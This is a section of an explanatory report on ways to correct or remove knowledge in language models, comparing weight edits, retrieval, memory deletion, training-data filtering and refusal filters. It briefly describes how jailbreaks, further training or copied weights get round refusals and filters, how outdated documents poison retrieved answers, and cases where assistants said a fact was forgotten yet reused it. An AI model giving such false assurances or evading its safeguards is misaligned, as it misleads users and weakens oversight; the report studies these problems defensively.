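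Methods that store one object for each subject and relation handle disputed questions badly, because they force the developer to choose one view. A developer can avoid some of these choices by teaching the model who holds which view. For example, "The US task force recommends mammograms from 40" is true whatever the best starting age is.

Attributing each view to its source isn't enough for every disagreement. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs to hear that large studies have found no link, not that opinions differ. Someone still has to decide which disagreements are serious, and a developer who leaves this to an official body will sometimes adopt its mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. Editing a model to match that announcement would have introduced an error.

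The company that trains a model currently makes most decisions about what to change in its knowledge. The European right to correction covers only personal data, not disputes about medicine or history. If governments gained a general power to order corrections, they could use it to remove an embarrassing death toll as easily as a false claim about a cure. Chatbot users can't see that an answer has changed the way newspaper readers can by comparing an article with older copies.

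This suggests that developers should be slower to edit a fact the more seriously people dispute it. They should also let outsiders see what they have changed.

### What a public record would need

Youssef and colleagues propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge" for publishers who disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they updated. Hosting platforms would reward these publishers by displaying their models more prominently. But someone who plants a lie in a model won't declare it, and a badge might make that model look more trustworthy.

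A useful record would have to contain more than the method and the new fact. The change in Cochrane's verdict on long-term antibiotics for children with recurrent urinary infections shows what an entry might include:

| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new statements | From "not enough information" to "may reduce repeat infections, but the benefit may be small" | Shows whether the edit kept the uncertainty |
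| Evidence and its date | The 2019 Cochrane review | Lets others check the claim |
| Who requested and approved the change | The developer's medical staff | Reveals pressure from companies or governments |
| Model version and fingerprint | The exact files before and after | Ties the record to a particular model |
| Test results | Rewordings, related treatments, warnings and refusals | Shows what else changed |
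| Review date and route for objections | When Cochrane next updates the review | Makes it easier to correct a bad edit |

Some entries could not be fully public. Listing a deleted home address would publish it again, and attackers could use a detailed list of deleted weapons knowledge to learn what to look for. For these entries, the public record could give the type of information, the reason for removing it and the number of deletions, while an independent auditor checks the full entries. The auditor would also need access to the weights, because the record would include only the changes that someone chose to report.

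## Would retraining, search or refusals do the job instead?

Developers could avoid most of the risks of editing by not changing a finished model's weights. They already replace their models every few months and connect them to search, so users can often get a current answer even when the weights contain an old one. This is a good reason not to edit most outdated facts, but a weaker one when a developer wants to keep knowledge from people who can download the model, or when nobody thinks to look a fact up.

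### How old is a new model's knowledge?

Retraining a model just to correct a few facts would cost far too much, but developers train new models for other reasons and can include newer text. The table gives dates for five 2026 models, based on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and the developers' other documentation.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Gap |
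|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some fields | September 2026 | About 5 months, but 19 in some fields |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2026 | About 14 months |

A model's knowledge becomes more outdated after its release. Anthropic will keep Fable 5.1 until at least September 2027, when the model's newest training data will be 14 months old. Amazon's cloud service will keep OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra until at least the same month, when that model's data will be 16 months old. Cheaper models can be further behind. In September 2026 Anthropic still offered Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ends in February 2025.

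Frequent releases don't guarantee newer knowledge either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four versions of Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. But version 3.8 builds on 3.7, and its knowledge of some fields still stops in January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

New models seem to learn well-known changes eventually. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They asked 12 models about the medical cases without giving them any documents. All 12 did almost perfectly on changes that came years before their training. On recent changes, GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder, since the two sets covered different topics. Models may never learn obscure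 changes, such as the revised Cochrane verdicts, as reliably as well-known ones.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval can supply a fact on the day it changes. In a common design, one program turns every document in a collection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. It then calculates

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a document. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they don't. The program adds the most similar documents to the prompt before the model answers.

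The developer can correct an answer by replacing a document, which takes seconds, leaves the weights unchanged and gives the user a source to check. However, the formula for scoring documents doesn't include their dates. An old guideline and its replacement cover the same subject in similar words, so both will probably score highly.

### When a model ignores the document

Retrieval helps only if the model uses the retrieved text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by giving five models false statements about 450 subjects, such as the wrong director for a film. When the statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered from their stored knowledge and then saw the statement as a new source that disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

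All five models were more likely to keep their own answer when the subject was popular. In this second kind of test, Llama 4 Maverick accepted about 85% of the false statements on the least popular third of subjects, but 54% on the most popular third.

The models were right to resist these false statements. But a true update also contradicts what a model learned, so the same tendency could make it reject a correction. If a user asks who the German chancellor is and the model answers "Scholz", it may be less likely to accept a news article that names Merz than if it had read the article before answering.

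Facts that change may be especially hard to correct by supplying a document. *Three Regimes* mostly covered stable facts, such as who directed a film. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests that also included disputed facts and facts that change over time, and supplied documents influenced models' answers least on these. A model's training data probably contained several different answers to such a question, and the document only adds another.

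The developer's instructions also have a large effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false statement 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A developer can have the opposite effect by telling a model to trust the documents it receives.

### When the document is outdated

Telling a model to trust its documents is risky if some of them are old. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and added a short piece of genuine but outdated guidance. They then measured

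poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were correct without the document

When the old guidance had a neutral label and the prompt didn't tell the models to follow it, it overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. These figures come from only about 50 questions for each model, but the instruction also raised the rate in every other comparison of models and subjects.

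Stronger models are also vulnerable to outdated documents. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers to medical questions. Models were most resistant on software questions, where four open models that had the instruction still followed outdated documents at rates between 17% and 35%. When the researchers supplied current documents instead, the models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use documents but don't reliably detect outdated ones.

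A rough calculation shows how many outdated documents a retrieval system can tolerate. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model gets right without help, *s* the share for which it receives an outdated document, and *p* the poisoning rate. Suppose a current document always produces the right answer, and an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer. Then

accuracy with retrieval = (1 − s) + s × a × (1 − p)

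If outdated documents turn 37% of a model's correct answers wrong (the poisoning rate), a model that is right 80% of the time benefits from retrieval as long as fewer than about 40% of its documents are outdated. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 12%, and instructing that model to follow the documents lowers it to about 7%. Developers therefore have to maintain the documents more carefully as a model's stored knowledge improves.

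Telling models when advice expired helped more than telling them the current date. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The advice expired between the two dates, but the models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

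In the two large models, the researchers also copied the internal activity at the answering date from a prompt in which the advice still applied into one in which it had expired. This moved the model's preference most of the way back to the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect. The large models can therefore compare dates and act on the result, but they usually need someone to state the end date.

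Most documents have a publication date but no end date, because their writers rarely know when new evidence will replace them, so someone has to add the end date later. A program that ranked newer documents higher reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour old documents.

### Retrieval and further training in medicine

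Retrieval can also be combined with changes to the weights. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a conflicting version of each, for example by changing a blood sugar threshold or replacing one drug with another. A language model then turned each current and altered recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, one neutral and ten with a complication, such as a patient who had diagnosed himself. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in the resulting 4,290 scenarios, half of which contained the current advice and half the altered advice.

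GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. GPT-4o had the highest average of the two scores, at 65%, while a model that endorsed everything would average 50%.

Wu and colleagues call the altered advice "pseudo-outdated" because they invented it. Most of it was probably never in any guideline, so a model that endorsed it may have been agreeing with plausible advice rather than recalling old medicine. The study is better evidence about rejecting false medical statements than about forgetting outdated ones.

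The researchers then tried two remedies. For retrieval, they gave the model the two most similar recommendations from the list of 195 current ones, and the right one was among them 92% of the time. For further training, they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one and minimises

−log σ( β × log[ P(current) now ÷ P(current) before ] − β × log[ P(altered) now ÷ P(altered) before ] )

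The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The loss falls as the current advice becomes more likely relative to the altered advice, so DPO trains the model both to give the current advice and to avoid the altered advice.

Every model tested with retrieval endorsed more of the current advice. The effect on altered advice was mixed, and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, became worse at rejecting it and contradicted themselves more. When Llama endorsed at least one of the two versions of a recommendation, current or altered, it endorsed both 45% of the time on its own and 70% of the time with retrieval. A retrieved recommendation may have made the altered one look familiar, since the two differ by only a few words.

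DPO alone lowered Llama's contradiction rate only slightly, to 43%, but DPO with retrieval lowered it to 26%. For Ministral, the combination lowered the rate from 34% to 10%. The combination also gave the best overall accuracy in all three models the researchers tried it on.

The conditions favoured both remedies: the document collection contained the answer to every question and nothing outdated, and the researchers trained each model until it had memorised all 195 pairs. The models had at most about eight billion weights, and larger models may need the training less. Still, the result suggests that developers don't have to choose between supplying documents and changing weights, because further training can teach a model to use a document properly.

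### Deleting what is stored outside the weights

Keeping facts outside the weights doesn't always make them easy to delete, as assistants that remember their users show. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives examples from three products. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a personal fact, and ChatGPT used it in its next reply. Copilot said it would not retain a fact, and the user also removed it from the saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual messages, but its later replies still contained clues to the deleted text. These examples show that an assistant's assurance is not enough to establish that a fact is gone, though they don't show how often deletion fails.

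Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" and the assistant later recommends a café near the Louvre. If the user's message is deleted, the model can still infer from the recommendation where the user lives. Searching for messages that mention Paris would miss the recommendation.

Ohrimenko therefore proposes a stricter rule. To delete a message, the system must also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its prompt, every reply written with one of those replies in its prompt, and so on. If every prompt includes the previous exchange, this rule removes the whole conversation from that point on. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, deletes less by giving the model at most five relevant earlier messages and recording which ones were in the prompt for each reply. It still deletes some harmless replies, because having a message in the prompt doesn't mean the model used it.

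Some researchers have trained language models from the start to keep their facts in a database. Such a model has something close to the row for France that an ordinary model lacks, so a developer can correct or remove it directly. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested how well deletion works in such a model. They removed a fact and all its known aliases, then asked about the fact with the database connected and then disconnected. They did this 12,228 times, using 13 databases and six styles of question.

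With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so hardly any of the facts seemed to be in its weights. With the database connected, it gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of tests on the original database and in 13.6% on one that the researchers had filled with related entries. For example, if someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, the model may still find "Washington, D.C." in an entry for the seat of the US government.

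With that database, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly before any deletion, so 13.6% is still about two-fifths of its earlier accuracy. Deletion worked far better with the original database, where accuracy fell from about 46% to 1%. The audit also relied on ordinary questions, so it can't rule out that further training would bring some facts back from the weights.

A developer who uses such a database still has to find every entry that reveals a fact. This is much like choosing a forget set, but mistakes are easier to repair because the developer can inspect the entries and restore any that were wrongly deleted.

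### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter out unwanted text before training so that the model never learns it. If the filter catches all of that text, the result is exactly what ideal deletion would produce.

Filtering training data has produced its best results with dangerous knowledge. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models treated with existing unlearning methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering probably lasts longer because further training has to teach the subject from the beginning, whereas a little training may be enough to restore knowledge after unlearning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous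 information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

Filtering works less well on false claims than on dangerous knowledge. A filter can look for words associated with pathogens, but a false statement about a drug uses the same vocabulary as a true one. A standard safety filter missed almost all the false answers in the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. A developer who knows that a paper has been retracted can remove it, but may miss hundreds of articles that repeat its findings.

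A filter can't identify facts that will change after training. Removing every document that is already outdated isn't a good solution either, because a model needs old guidelines to answer questions about the past and explain why doctors changed their advice. Labelling these documents with the period in which they applied might work better, as it did in retrieval, but this would have to be tested in training.

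For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind filtered out "certain personal information and other sensitive data", along with text that failed its standards for quality and safety. It still warns that the models may make incorrect or outdated statements. Filtering also happens before training, so it can't help someone who asks for their data to be removed after training, unless the developer trains a new model.

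### Refusals and output filters

Refusals and filters block answers without removing the knowledge behind them. A model learns to refuse during training, while a filter is usually a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer.

Anthropic sells essentially the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but lacks its safety classifiers, and only participants in the Project Glasswing programme can use it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity without safeguards. The classifiers therefore restrict the public's access to knowledge that is still in the weights.

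A filter has an advantage for dual-use knowledge because a company can switch it off for users it trusts, such as people who repair software vulnerabilities. The company can also improve the filter at any time without making the model accidentally forget other things.

A filter's main weakness is that it protects only the system it is attached to. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without it. Refusals are trained into the weights, so a copied model keeps them, but further training can remove them and jailbreaks can get around them. Even on a company's own servers, a filter can miss a disguised request or block an innocent one. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions are redirected to another model, which measures how often the filters interrupt people but not how many dangerous requests get through.

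Filters are less useful for correcting facts, because blocking a wrong date of birth for a public figure, for example, doesn't provide the right one. Programming is an exception, because a tool can recognise a retired command and insert its official replacement. Few other subjects have such a clear list of old and new answers.

### Where changing the weights still helps

#### Models that people download

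A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. In October 2026 Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash and automatically sent requests for it to version 3.8. It can't do this for Gemma, because developers download the models and keep their own copies. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, developers have downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google can't recall those copies, connect them to search or make their owners use a filter.

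Unwanted knowledge therefore has to be out of the weights before release. For weapons knowledge, the evidence for filtering the training data is stronger than the evidence for unlearning, because relearning restores much of what unlearning suppresses. Unlearning is more useful when a developer finds a problem after training but before release, especially if the aim is to stop a model from revealing someone's address unprompted rather than to defeat a determined attacker.

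Neither method can update copies of the model that people downloaded before a fact changed. The owners have to update those copies themselves, and many will never hear about the change.

#### Devices without a connection

The smaller Gemma 4 models can run on a phone or laptop, so people can use them without internet access. Live search is impossible offline, but the device can still search documents saved earlier. A clinic with an occasional connection could download a new guideline as easily as a correction to the model's weights. The guideline would be the safer choice, since staff can read it and adding it doesn't change the model.

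An edit makes more sense if a device is too slow to process long documents with every question. A single ROME edit is also small enough to send over a poor connection, because it is two lists of numbers. But the clinic would have to test the edited model, which is harder than reading a guideline.

#### Mistakes that nobody looks up

Retrieval usually begins with the user's question, so it may miss a fact that the question doesn't mention. Suppose a parent asks a model with 1975 medical knowledge what to pack for a family camping trip. The search finds pages about tents and weather, and the model adds aspirin for the children. Nothing in the question prompted a search about aspirin, and the parent may not notice the mistake.

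This is the best argument for correcting the weights, but little direct evidence supports it. None of the studies described here measures how often a stored error affects the answer to a question that doesn't mention it. The search in Wu and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time, but that tells us little about such cases because the researchers built each scenario around a particular recommendation.

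An edit would also have to affect the packing list, which is a reason to prefer training on synthetic documents to shallower methods such as AlphaEdit. A developer could instead have the model list the claims its answer depends on and look each one up before replying. That would take longer and might miss an assumption the model doesn't list, but it wouldn't risk damaging the model's other knowledge.

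### Matching the remedy to the problem

No single remedy works for every kind of unwanted knowledge. The table includes bad aims because advocates of unlearning sometimes hope to remove them too, although training a model to reason about ethical dilemmas produced the best results.

| Problem | Remedy with the best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Retrieval from documents that state when they stopped applying, plus newer models for widely reported changes | Someone has to maintain the end dates, and the model may not look the fact up |
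| False fact | Retrieval combined with training against the false statement | Researchers tested the combination on only three small models |
| Personal data | Filtering before training, and deleting stored messages together with the replies that depended on them | Filtering comes too late for people who object after training |
| Dangerous knowledge | Output filters for models on a company's servers, and filtered training data for models that people download | Disguised requests can pass a filter, and users can supply missing information in the prompt |
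| Bad aims | Training on advice that explains the ethical reasons for acting well | Alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts |
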